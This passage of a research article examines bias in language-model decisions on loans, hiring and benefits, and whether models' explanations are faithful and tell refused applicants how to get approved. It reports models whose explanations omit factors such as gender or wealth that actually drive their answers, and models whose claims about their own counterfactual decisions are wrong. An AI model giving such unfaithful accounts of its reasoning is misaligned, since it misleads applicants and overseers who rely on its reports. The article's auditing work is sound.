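Newer models often show smaller gaps, at least with simple prompts. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applicants who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points. Each later model either showed no significant gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

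A small average gap can hide many individual reversals. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, gave different decisions to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The gap implies that about 2,180 of these pairs favored the Black name and about 1,460 the white one. The usual test for such pairs, McNemar's test, calculates

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of pairs that favored each group. If a model favored the white applicant in 1,000 pairs and the Black applicant in another 1,000, the result would be almost zero. The employer could correctly report no average bias even though 2,000 pairs of identical applicants had got different decisions. Some of those differences might come from the particular names and not from race, but that would be little comfort to the people rejected.

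The direction of a gap can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. On average, all five gave estimates 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. Part of the gap came from stereotyped adjectives that the researchers had added, but in some models the male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate. So a model that favors women when selecting candidates for interview might still suggest paying them less.

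### Comparing stated and actual influence

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a way to measure the gap between the factors a model's explanations mention and those that affect its answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the younger candidate, now a man, 30% of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

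The method gives each factor two scores. The first is its causal effect, which is how far the model's answers shift when the factor changes:

effect = average over changed values of D(P(answer | changed case) ‖ P(answer | original case))

Here P is the distribution of answers over repeated runs, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence can detect a change that makes a refusal more likely but not certain, which a count of reversed decisions can miss. The second score is the share of explanations that present the factor as an influence. The faithfulness of the explanations is the correlation between the two scores across all the factors in a case.

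Matton and colleagues applied this to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, collecting 50 responses to each version of a question. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03, but never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. The model usually declined to choose, saying the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help, so its caution apparently depended on the mention of wealth.

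Average faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, but the margins of error overlap too much to rank the three models. A model can also score high when its explanations leave out an important factor. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question because its explanations cited the men's tasks, which affected its answers. But they almost never mentioned the men's wealth, which had an effect of 0.28. A lender using this method should check each protected characteristic separately rather than rely on the overall correlation.

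### Looking for factors that nobody has named

These tests require the checker to know which factors to change. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes a way to search for factors the checker doesn't already know about. A language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests factors that might matter. For each factor, a program then produces two versions of many more cases, differing in that factor. The method reports a factor if changing it shifts decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other, and if the tested model gives the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where its decision changed.

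In one test, the researchers planted 40 biases and told the model to hide them, and the method found 34. The method can find only factors that the first model suggests, so a lender should add its own. Finding an unstated factor also doesn't show that the factor is improper, because a model may leave a legitimate reason unstated.

In 2,500 loan applications, the search found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others. Where the decision changed, its responses mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time. By contrast, Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned one race-related factor 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, though, Grok's responses would note a demographic detail and dismiss it as irrelevant. The search counts such a remark as a mention, but a claim that a factor didn't matter needs testing as much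 as a failure to mention it.

### "I would have decided the same for a man"

Suppose a woman who was refused a loan asks whether her gender played a part, and the model answers, "I would have decided the same for a man." This is a counterfactual explanation in which changing the record leaves the decision the same. It requires the model to predict its own decision, as does the claim that a higher salary would have got her the loan. The model's ability to state that gender shouldn't matter is not evidence of what it would have decided for a man.

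*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* tested a closely related claim on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as loans and promotions. The researchers recorded the log-odds of "yes" when the prompt stated the person's race and gender and when it stated neither. For GPT-4.1, the two differed by 3.85 on average. When the researchers stated the person's race and gender and asked GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without knowing them, its answers were 9.24 away from those it gave when it really didn't know, a larger gap than when it was simply asked to decide.

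These distances show that the model's statements about its own behaviour were unreliable, and that telling it to ignore race and gender didn't fix this. They don't show how many decisions would have been reversed. Moving from a 99% to a 99.99% chance of "yes", for example, is a shift of 4.6 in log-odds but makes almost no difference to an applicant.

To test the statement about the man, the checker changes the applicant's name, title, pronouns and any other detail that reveals her gender, then submits the record in a new conversation. As a control, the checker also submits the original record under another woman's name. If the model approves the man's version clearly more often than either woman's version, the statement is false.

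It is harder to show that the statement is true. With 200 runs each for the man's version and the original woman's version, and approval rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points. Even if the two rates came out equal, a man's chance of approval could still be up to about 10 points higher or lower than hers. The lender could tell her that it found no difference larger than that, but not that the decision would have been the same.

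## Why one changed factor often does not settle a decision

A checker who changes one factor at a time may find that no change reverses a refusal, even though the lender would approve a different record. Every factor then has a necessity of zero. This usually happens because the decision depends on a combination of factors, so an applicant who fixes only the problem she was told about may be refused again.

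### Independent reasons for refusal

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose credit history is shorter than two years or whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. An applicant fails both rules because she has one year of credit history and spends $1,500 of her $3,000 monthly income, or 50%, on debt payments.

To meet the second rule by changing only one factor, she would have to either cut her payments to 0.4 × $3,000 = $1,200 or raise her income to $1,500 / 0.4 = $3,750.

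| Change | Credit history | Payments as share of income | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 year | 50% | Refused |
| History rises to 2 years | 2 years | 50% | Refused |
| Payments fall to $1,200 | 1 year | 40% | Refused |
| Payments fall to zero | 1 year | 0% | Refused |
| Income rises to $3,750 | 1 year | 40% | Refused |
| Payments fall to $1,200 and income rises to $3,750 | 1 year | 32% | Refused |
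| History rises to 2 years and payments fall to $1,200 | 2 years | 40% | Approved |
| History rises to 2 years and income rises to $3,750 | 2 years | 40% | Approved |

No single change, however large, would reverse the refusal. "Your debt payments were too high for your income" is a true reason for it, but the claim "with lower debt payments you would have been approved" is false.

There are two independent reasons to refuse the applicant, each a set of facts that is enough for refusal whatever the other facts are. One is her single year of credit history. The other is her income of $3,000 combined with her payments of $1,500. Neither the income nor the payments would be enough alone, because she could afford the same payments on a higher income, or lower payments on the same income.

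Refusals with more than one reason may be common under real eligibility rules. Arunkumar V went through every possible record in a simplified version of the US food assistance rules and found that 2,176 of the 3,108 refusals had two or more reasons. These figures count each possible record once, so they don't give the share among real applicants.

### A successful change must touch every reason

If a change leaves all the facts in one of the reasons as they were, those facts are still enough for the lender to refuse. A successful change must therefore alter at least one fact in every independent reason. Our applicant has to change her credit history, and also her income or her payments.

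Changing a factor in every reason for refusal makes approval possible but doesn't guarantee it. The unchanged facts are no longer enough to cause a refusal by themselves, so some values of the changed factors will lead to approval. But if the applicant reapplies with 18 months of credit history and payments of $1,400, the lender will still refuse her, even though she has changed a factor in both reasons.

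This rule comes from work on finding faulty parts in machines. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) described a small adding circuit with five components, X1, X2, A1, A2 and O1, in which both outputs are wrong. The first error means X1 or X2 is faulty, and the second means X1, A2 or O1 is faulty. A fault in X1 could explain both errors. Otherwise, X2 must be faulty, together with A2 or O1. Reiter proved that the possible diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets, which contain at least one component from every such group and no unnecessary ones.

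Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, built on this result to explain the decisions of machine learning models. In their terms, a "why" explanation is a minimal set of facts that is sufficient for the decision. A "why not" explanation is a minimal set of facts that someone could change to get a different decision. They proved that the "why not" explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the "why" explanations, and the reverse. For the loan:

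- **Why:** {history}, {income, payments}
- **Why not:** {history, income}, {history, payments}

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a factor therefore appears in some "why" explanation exactly when it appears in some "why not" explanation. If the applicant's address is not part of any reason for the refusal, no minimal change that would reverse the decision will include it.

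Arunkumar V used the same theory to work out that an applicant who acts on a single stated reason can succeed only if that reason shares a factor with every other reason. In one set of rules for access to software, all the reasons involve the person's role, so a different role can remove all of them at once. The two reasons in the loan case share no factor, so the applicant can't get approved by acting on an explanation that names only one of them, as language models' explanations often do.

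### Points that add up

Suppose an employer scores applicants and interviews those with at least 60 points. An applicant has 40 points. A certificate, a better test result and a stronger reference would each add 10, and nothing else could raise her score. With any one of these she would have 50 points and still be rejected, but any two would get her an interview.

No single shortcoming is enough for a rejection, but any two of the three are, because she then can't score above 50 points. The three possible pairs are therefore three overlapping reasons for the rejection. Fixing one shortcoming still leaves the other two, so she needs two improvements to avoid being rejected.

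The lender that adds salary to five times the bank balance also uses a sum, but a single change can reverse its refusals. Salary has no upper limit in its formula, so a large enough raise makes up for any balance. The employer's applicant can't make up the shortfall with one improvement, because each is worth at most 10 points.

"A certificate would have helped you" is therefore true, but "with a certificate you would have got an interview" is false. A checker who sees the scores can discover this with three runs, one for each improvement. If the checker sees only acceptances and rejections, those runs don't show that the certificate helped, and the checker may wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant.

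### A factor that counts only with another

Some factors have no effect unless another one is present. Suppose a hospital interviews applicants who have either ten years of experience or both a degree and a licence. An applicant with five years of experience and neither credential still wouldn't get an interview if she added only a degree, but a colleague with the same experience who already has a licence would.

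If s is the applicant's score, the effect of having both factors beyond the sum of their separate effects is

interaction = s(both) − s(degree only) − s(licence only) + s(neither)

If an interview counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For the certificate and the test result in the previous example, the scores give 60 − 50 − 50 + 40 = 0, so the effects of those two factors add together. But if the checker used that employer's decisions instead of its scores, the answer would again be 1, because decisions alone don't show whether a factor added nothing or too little to change the decision.

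The applicant can still succeed with a single change. Both reasons for her rejection depend on her having less than ten years of experience. The first also depends on her having no degree, and the second on her having no licence. Five more years of experience would remove both reasons.

An interaction can also reverse the direction of an effect. Barocas and colleagues describe a model in which additional debt might hurt an applicant's chances when her income is lower but improve them when it is higher. Advice to reduce debt could then help some applicants and harm others.

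### How the search grows

A checker who doesn't know the rules has to test combinations of factors. The financial advisor experiment has 18 factors, which give 153 pairs (18 × 17 / 2), 816 triples (18 × 17 × 16 / 6) and a total of 262,143 combinations of one or more factors.

Each factor can also take more than one new value. With five alternatives per factor, the checker has 90 single changes to test, 3,825 changes to pairs and 102,000 changes to triples. Running each altered record three times to allow for randomness would take more than 300,000 runs for the triples alone.

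Reiter had the same problem with diagnosing machines. Testing every set of components, starting with the smallest, was too slow for large systems, so he computed diagnoses from groups of components that must each contain a fault. Finding the smallest hitting set, meaning the smallest set with at least one component from every group, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But modern solvers can do it in practice, according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023).

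This shortcut requires a description of the decision function that a program can reason about. It is hard to use with a large language model, because proving that some facts always lead to a refusal requires knowing the model's decision on every record that contains them, and re-runs cover only a sample of those records. A checker will usually have to test the single factors and the most plausible pairs, and shouldn't conclude from a failed search that nothing would have reversed the refusal.

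### Choosing among valid counterfactuals

When a search succeeds, it may find many answers. Once the loan applicant has two years of credit history, she can reduce her payments to $1,200 or raise her income to $3,750. She can also combine the two, for example by reducing her payments to $1,350 and raising her income to $3,375. Each option brings her payments to exactly 40% of her income, so each is valid and none changes more than necessary.

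A lender could choose the closest counterfactual, but which one is closest depends on how the lender compares a $300 cut in payments with a $750 rise in income. Wachter and colleagues proposed a distance that divides each change by how much that factor typically varies among applicants. If payments typically vary by $200 and income by $1,000, the cut counts as 300 / 200 = 1.5 and the rise as 750 / 1,000 = 0.75, so the lender would recommend a higher income. If payments instead vary by $500, the cut counts as 0.6, and the lender would recommend lower payments to the same applicant under the same rules.

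Barocas and colleagues object that such scales come from the lender's data and don't measure how hard a change would be for the applicant. Someone with savings might be able to pay off a debt tomorrow, while someone else might find it easier to work more hours. The lender usually doesn't know which change is easier for a given applicant, and finding out would mean collecting more information about people's private lives.

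The lender's interests may also affect which change it recommends. Barocas and colleagues point out that a loan decision includes an interest rate, so a lender could recommend the change that leads to its most profitable loan. An applicant who would accept only a low rate might follow the advice and end up with an offer she doesn't want. Recommending whatever is easiest to change can hide that the decision depended mainly on something she can't change, such as her race.

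Wachter and colleagues thought several different counterfactuals would often be more informative than the closest one. Offering more of them lets applicants choose for themselves, but it also reveals more of the lender's model, which the lender may want to keep secret. The choice of software matters too. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual and finds that nearly all existing methods produce the same type.

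### Linked factors

The examples so far have changed one factor and left the others alone, but in practice changing one often changes others. Suppose the loan applicant decides to raise her income by getting a degree. While she studies, she works fewer hours and earns $2,000 a month, so her payments rise to 75% of her income. Two years later she has three years of credit history and a job that pays $3,750 a month, the income the lender told her she needed. But she also has a student loan with payments of $200 a month. Her total payments are now $1,700, or 45% of her income, and the lender refuses her again because she would now need to earn $4,250.

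The lender's counterfactual was valid, because the lender would have approved a record with two years of history, an income of $3,750 and payments of $1,500. But the way the applicant reached the higher income also changed her payments.

Barocas and colleagues argue that advice based on counterfactuals depends on four assumptions that are easy to overlook:

1. **A change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do.** "Increase your income" could mean changing jobs, working longer hours or waiting for a raise. Waiting also lengthens the person's employment, so she may need a smaller raise than the explanation suggests.
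2. **The lender's data are enough to compare different factors.** In one lender's data, a year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in another's to $10,000.
3. **The rest of the person's life doesn't matter.** Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in the old one just to lengthen her employment.
4. **The model has convenient properties.** It stays the same over time, is monotone, and gives only yes-or-no answers.

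A useful explanation might also have to name factors the applicant should not change, such as her length of employment if she is thinking of changing jobs. Barocas and colleagues argue from examples and don't measure how often such advice fails. They call for research on what people do after receiving an explanation.

### Choosing an action instead of a record

Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the cheapest action that would lead to an approval, instead of the closest record that the lender would approve. This requires a causal model, a set of equations describing how each factor depends on the others. For the applicant in their example, who saves 30% of her salary, the calculation has three steps:

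1. Find what is particular to this person. At her salary of $75,000, the equation predicts a balance of 0.3 × 75,000 = $22,500, so her actual $25,000 is $2,500 more than expected.
2. Change the factor she would act on, here by raising her salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate the factors that depend on it. Her balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

The lender then bases its decision on the recalculated record. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the factors a counterfactual names is generally guaranteed to produce the record it describes if and only if none of those factors affects any others.

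Some factors can change, but not directly through a person's actions. Race can't change at all. A credit score can change, but only as a result of something else, such as higher savings, while a bank balance is something the person can act on directly. "Raise your credit score" is therefore incomplete advice, even if a higher score would have reversed the refusal.

Karimi and colleagues tested their causal method on old German credit records, using four factors: gender, age, amount borrowed and repayment period. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the closest counterfactual was to wait until he was 38. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which, according to its equations, would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 applicants, following ordinary counterfactuals took on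 average 39% more effort than following the causal method with one scoring model, and 65% more with another.

These savings depend on the causal model, which Karimi and colleagues fitted to the data after assuming which factors affect which. Nobody followed the advice and reapplied. The man would also receive a smaller loan than he asked for, so part of the saving comes from changing the request. A lender would rarely know the true causal model, and *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) develops a probabilistic version of the method for such cases.

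### Changing a résumé through a causal graph

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built test data in which the links between factors are known because the researchers chose them. One of their three datasets is about résumé screening. Gender, race and age affect a candidate's education, and age and education affect work experience. Education also affects volunteering and certificates, both directly and through other factors. The candidate's quality is

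quality = 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + chance

rounded to 0 (not recommended), 1 (potential hire) or 2 (recommended). Education runs from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate, experience from 0 to 2, and the other two factors are 0 or 1.

GPT-4o used these factors to write a personal statement for each candidate. To create a counterfactual, the researchers changed one factor and recalculated everything that depended on it, keeping the chance terms the same. GPT-4o then wrote a new statement following the same outline.

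Suppose a candidate has a high school education, 6 to 10 years of experience (level 1), no volunteering and no certificates. With a chance term of zero, her quality is 0.3, which rounds to "not recommended". If we change only her education to a doctorate, her quality becomes 0.3 × (3 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 1.2, or "potential hire". But with some values of the other chance terms, the doctorate also leads to volunteering, certificates and the highest level of experience, which raises her quality to 0.3 × (3 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 2.1, or "recommended".

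More education never reduces experience in these equations, but a real person who leaves work to study may lose several years of experience. Toker and colleagues need known links so that they can check whether an explanation method correctly estimates a factor's effect. They don't claim that their graph matches the real world.

They tested eight such methods on five models. The best one looks for an existing text that is similar to the original but has the changed factor, instead of writing a counterfactual. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it put pairs of effects in the right order about 74% of the time. When a language model wrote the counterfactuals, the error was 0.55 and the order was right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing.

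In an earlier benchmark based on restaurant reviews, counterfactuals written by language models did better than this kind of matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that this was because people wrote the reference answers by making small edits, which language models imitate well. On the new data, the language model had to predict how a change would affect other factors, while the matching methods could draw on texts produced by the same equations. This gave matching an advantage, but the comparison still shows that a natural-looking edit can misrepresent a change when factors are linked.

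### What simple rules avoid

A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by using a few written rules under which an improvement never hurts the applicant. For a decision tree with yes-or-no factors, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can find every minimal change for an applicant without trying all the combinations, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree.

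Monotonicity helps even if the checker can't read the rules. The checker first sets every factor the applicant could change to its best possible value. If the lender still refuses, no change she can make will get her approved. If the lender approves, the checker restores her real values one at a time, keeping each one that doesn't reverse the approval.

In the loan case, the checker might start with ten years of credit history, an income of $10,000 and no debt payments. Restoring the payments to $1,500 makes no difference at that income. Restoring the income to $3,000 then causes a refusal, so the checker undoes that step. Restoring the credit history also causes a refusal and is undone, which leaves history and income as the factors to change. The procedure takes four runs with these three factors and 19 runs with 18 factors. If the checker restores income before payments, the factors to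 change are history and payments instead, so someone still has to choose between valid counterfactuals.

An applicant can have several reasons for refusal even when the rules are monotone, as in the loan example, where no single change satisfies them. But the loan rules are short enough for the lender to publish: "We require at least two years of credit history and debt payments of no more than 40% of income." The applicant can then choose her own way to qualify, and can see that a student loan would count against her. People may find such limits easier to use, since VanNostrand and colleagues found that participants in a simulated loan study understood ranges of acceptable values better than single values. When a language model decides from a long prompt, there may be no equivalent set of limits to publish, and a checker can't assume that the model is monotone.

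## Testing whether acting on the explanation reverses a refusal

A family applies for public housing in the United States. Its income is low enough, but its net assets exceed the $100,000 limit and it owns a home it could live in. Gemma 4 12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, is given the application, the rules and the refusal. It produces an explanation that correctly identifies the family's assets as over the limit and cites the correct regulation. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing agency will refuse the application again because the family still owns the home.

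Arunkumar V opens with this case in a study of refusals based on written rules in the model's prompt. The study measures whether the refused person could get approved by acting on the explanation.

The regulation *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets* (eCFR) forbids housing agencies to rent to a family if either obstacle applies. A home doesn't count against a family that is offering it for sale, so the family in the example might become eligible by reducing its assets and putting its home on the market. But it has no reason to list the home if it hears only about the assets.

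Gemma's figure of $100,000, which came from its prompt, is also out of date. The limit rises with inflation, and HUD, the US housing department, lists it as $105,574 for 2026 in its table of adjusted values. According to HUD's *Notice PIH 2026-15* (2026), HUD will fully enforce the new asset and property rules at most local housing agencies from January 1, 2027.

### Recourse validity

Recourse is a change the person can make that would get them the other decision. An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the factors it cites, with the request itself unchanged, would reverse the refusal. Let x be the refused record, f the decision function, and C the set of cited factors, leaving out any that describe what the person is asking for. The explanation is recourse-valid if there is a record y such that

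f(y) = approve and yₖ = xₖ for every factor k outside C

To test whether acting on the explanation can reverse a refusal, a checker re-runs the decision with each combination of values for the cited factors, keeping every other factor unchanged. Two factors with three possible values each take at most nine runs. If an improvement never hurts an applicant under the rules, one run with the best value of each cited factor is enough.

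Gemma's explanation fails because it cites only the family's assets. An explanation that cited both the assets and the home would pass. In general, an explanation has to cite at least one factor from every independent reason for the refusal.

An explanation can pass without stating any of those reasons in full. For the loan applicant whose credit history is too short and whose debt payments are too high for her income, "Your credit history is too short and your payments are too high" passes, although it doesn't mention her income.

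The request has to stay the same because people can sometimes get approval by asking for something they don't want. One set of software rules in the study restricts new installations but not updates. Changing the request to an update would get it approved, but wouldn't help someone who needs a new installation.

Recourse validity is a lenient test. An explanation passes if some set of values for the cited factors would reverse the refusal, even if it doesn't give those values. It also passes if it cites every factor the person could change, as long as some combination of changes leads to approval. Arunkumar V therefore also reports precision, the share of cited factors that belong to at least one reason for the refusal.

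### Seven sets of rules

The study turned seven sets of published rules into small programs that approve or refuse any possible record. Two are example policies for Cedar, a language for writing rules about access to software, and two are for Gatekeeper, which controls what programs may run on a company's servers. The other three cover food assistance, student aid and public housing. Each program has five to ten factors, each with only a few possible values, so the study could go through every record and compute every reason for each refusal.

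| Rules | Factors | Possible records | Refusals | Refusals with two or more reasons | Share of those in which no single reason gives recourse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document sharing (Cedar) | 10 | 5,376 | 4,504 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Code hosting (Cedar) | 7 | 704 | 336 | 16 | 0% |
| Approved software sources (Gatekeeper) | 5 | 576 | 448 | 192 | 100% |
| Programs with special privileges (Gatekeeper) | 9 | 1,152 | 276 | 56 | 100% |
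| Food assistance | 10 | 3,456 | 3,108 | 2,176 | 95% |
| Student aid | 10 | 3,456 | 3,428 | 3,246 | 99.8% |
| Public housing | 10 | 2,304 | 2,292 | 2,204 | 100% |

Under six of the seven sets of rules, someone refused for several reasons can almost never reverse the refusal by acting on just one. The code-hosting rules are the exception because all their reasons involve the user's role.

Student aid shows how a refusal can have several reasons. *Student eligibility* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists many conditions, and with few exceptions a student must meet all of them. These include making satisfactory academic progress, not being in default on a federal student loan, not owing back an overpaid grant, and meeting the citizenship requirements. A student with a defaulted loan and too little academic progress has two independent reasons for refusal, and repaying the loan removes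 only one.

Food assistance has similar conditions but more exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026) gives the usual financial limits as income of 130% of the federal poverty level before deductions and 100% after, and assets of $3,000. Rules on work, study and citizenship also apply. But states can drop the asset limit and raise the limit on income before deductions to as much as 200%, so "your savings are too high" may be a true reason for a refusal in one state but not in another. A model therefore needs the rules of the applicant's state to explain a real refusal.

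Some applicants can't do anything to reverse a refusal. Among refusals with several reasons, facts the applicant can't change are enough on their own for a refusal in 45% of the food assistance records, 70% of the student aid records and 86% of the public housing records. These are again shares of possible records, not of real applicants. For example, someone who already has a bachelor's degree can't get a Pell Grant, and the public housing rules permanently exclude people on a lifetime sex offender register.

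### Twenty models

From each set of rules, Arunkumar V drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420. Eleven open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters explained all of them. Four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters and five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI explained only the 210 with several reasons. The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for the audit log, the record an organization keeps of its decisions. Each model answered each prompt it received five times, and across all the prompts the 20 models wrote 141,750 explanations.

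Another language model, Qwen3-14B, listed the factors that each explanation gave as reasons. A program then computed whether changing those factors could reverse the refusal. To check the lists, one person labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the program gave the same result with these labels in 95% of cases. In eight of the disagreements the explanation passed only with the automatic labels, and in one only with the human labels, so the results may slightly overstate how often the models' explanations pass.

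This table covers the refusals that had several reasons. The last column is for a prompt with an added instruction to name every rule that caused the refusal.

| Model | States a true reason | Gives recourse | Gives recourse, benefit rules only | Gives recourse when asked for every rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
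| Gemma-4-31B | 80% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 94% | 87% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 92% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 77% | 74% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82% | 70% | 50% | 84% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 92% | 67% | 44% | 91% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 96% | 65% | 37% | 88% |
| Phi-4-14B | 93% | 57% | 36% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87% | 55% | 44% | 90% |
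| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 54% | 32% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 51% | 16% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% | 47% | 35% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 44% | 40% | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92% | 40% | 11% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 31% | 9% | 55% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 74% | 24% | 5% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88% | 23% | 7% | 84% |

The five frontier models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of these refusals, and the eleven smallest models in 23% to 70%. False reasons do not explain this gap. On public housing, the smallest models stated a true reason 99% of the time on average but gave recourse in only 20% of cases.

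More capable models generally had higher recourse validity. Across 15 models, its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, was 0.88. But models with similar index scores could differ widely. Recourse validity was 40% for Qwen3-14B, which scored 138 on the index, and 97% for Gemma-4-31B, which scored 143.

The number of reasons also made a large difference. The "reasoning on" column covers four open models that reasoned at length about the case before answering.

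| Independent reasons | Small models | Small models, asked for every rule | Open models, reasoning on | Frontier models | Factors that have to change, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

Even with the frontier models, about one in six applicants refused for four or more reasons had no recourse. Six of the nine models in the reasoning and frontier columns were below 80% on these cases. The last row covers only 34 refusals, so small differences between models there mean little.

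### Why checks of correctness miss the problem

An organization might check its explanations by asking whether the stated reasons are true. Arunkumar V measured how well such checks identify explanations that give recourse, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A check that passes 90% of the good explanations has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, if it also passes 90% of the bad ones, and 0.9 if it passes only 10% of the bad ones.

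For the small models, checking whether the explanation stated a true reason was a good test of whether acting on it would reverse the refusal when there was one reason (AUROC 0.93), but no better than chance when there were several (AUROC 0.49). With several reasons, a true explanation may name only part of what the applicant has to change.

Explanations that covered exactly one reason completely gave recourse in 49% of cases, about the same as the 48% for explanations that covered none. An explanation that covers no reason completely can still give recourse because it can mention one factor from each of several reasons, as in the loan example. Explanations that covered two or more reasons completely gave recourse in 75% of cases.

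The small models also seem to concentrate on one reason and neglect the others. All eleven gave recourse less often than they would have by picking the same number of factors at random from those that belonged to at least one reason. The largest shortfall was 26 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Asking a language model to judge the explanation

Many organizations use a second language model to check the first one's output. Arunkumar V gave three models the case, the rules and an explanation, and asked each to rate from 1 to 5 whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. Each model rated 2,800 explanations. The table gives the AUROC of each rating for identifying explanations that give recourse.

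| Judge | Reasons are true | Acting on them would work | Overall quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 for stating true reasons, so that rating could hardly separate good explanations from bad. The question about acting on the explanation separated them much better, because the judge had to consider what would happen after the change. The quality ratings were more accurate because they came right after that question. When GPT-6 Luna answered each question separately for 700 of the explanations, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, but its AUROC for the question about acting was still 0.97.

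An AUROC of 0.97 means that if we pick at random one explanation that gives recourse and one that doesn't, GPT-6 Luna will rate the one that gives recourse higher about 97% of the time. The share of its verdicts that are correct may not be 97%, because it also depends on the rating an explanation needs to pass. An agency would need explanations whose outcomes it had already computed to set that rating, and also to choose a judge, since Qwen3.8-27B did poorly on the same question. If the agency can run its rules as a program, it can test every explanation directly without a judge.

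*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found judges much weaker at a related task. Six models made and justified decisions under written rules about contracts, regulations, policies and basketball trades. On average, 40% of the justifications for correct decisions were incomplete, meaning they left out or misjudged something the rules required. Eighteen evaluators, most of them language models with detailed instructions on what completeness meant, tried to identify the incomplete justifications. The best had an AUROC of 0.57, and GPT-6.1 Sol had 0.56.

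Completeness is a different standard from recourse validity. In Arunkumar V's data, 23% of the explanations that gave recourse were incomplete. Completeness may also be harder to judge, because the judge has to notice everything that is missing, while judging recourse only requires working through one changed case. The same judge may therefore do well on recourse and still miss omissions.

### What improved the explanations

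Asking what should change did not help. Arunkumar V told three small models to say exactly what would have to be different for the request to succeed, and their recourse validity stayed within six percentage points of the standard prompt. Other prompts made more difference:

| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short note for the audit log | 40% | 23% | 31% |
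| What would need to change? | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Explanation for the applicant, any length | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Name every rule | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| Smallest sufficient change supplied | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Every reason supplied | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Asking the models to address the applicant helped mainly because it allowed longer answers. When they had to do so in two to four sentences, they did about as well as with the standard prompt.

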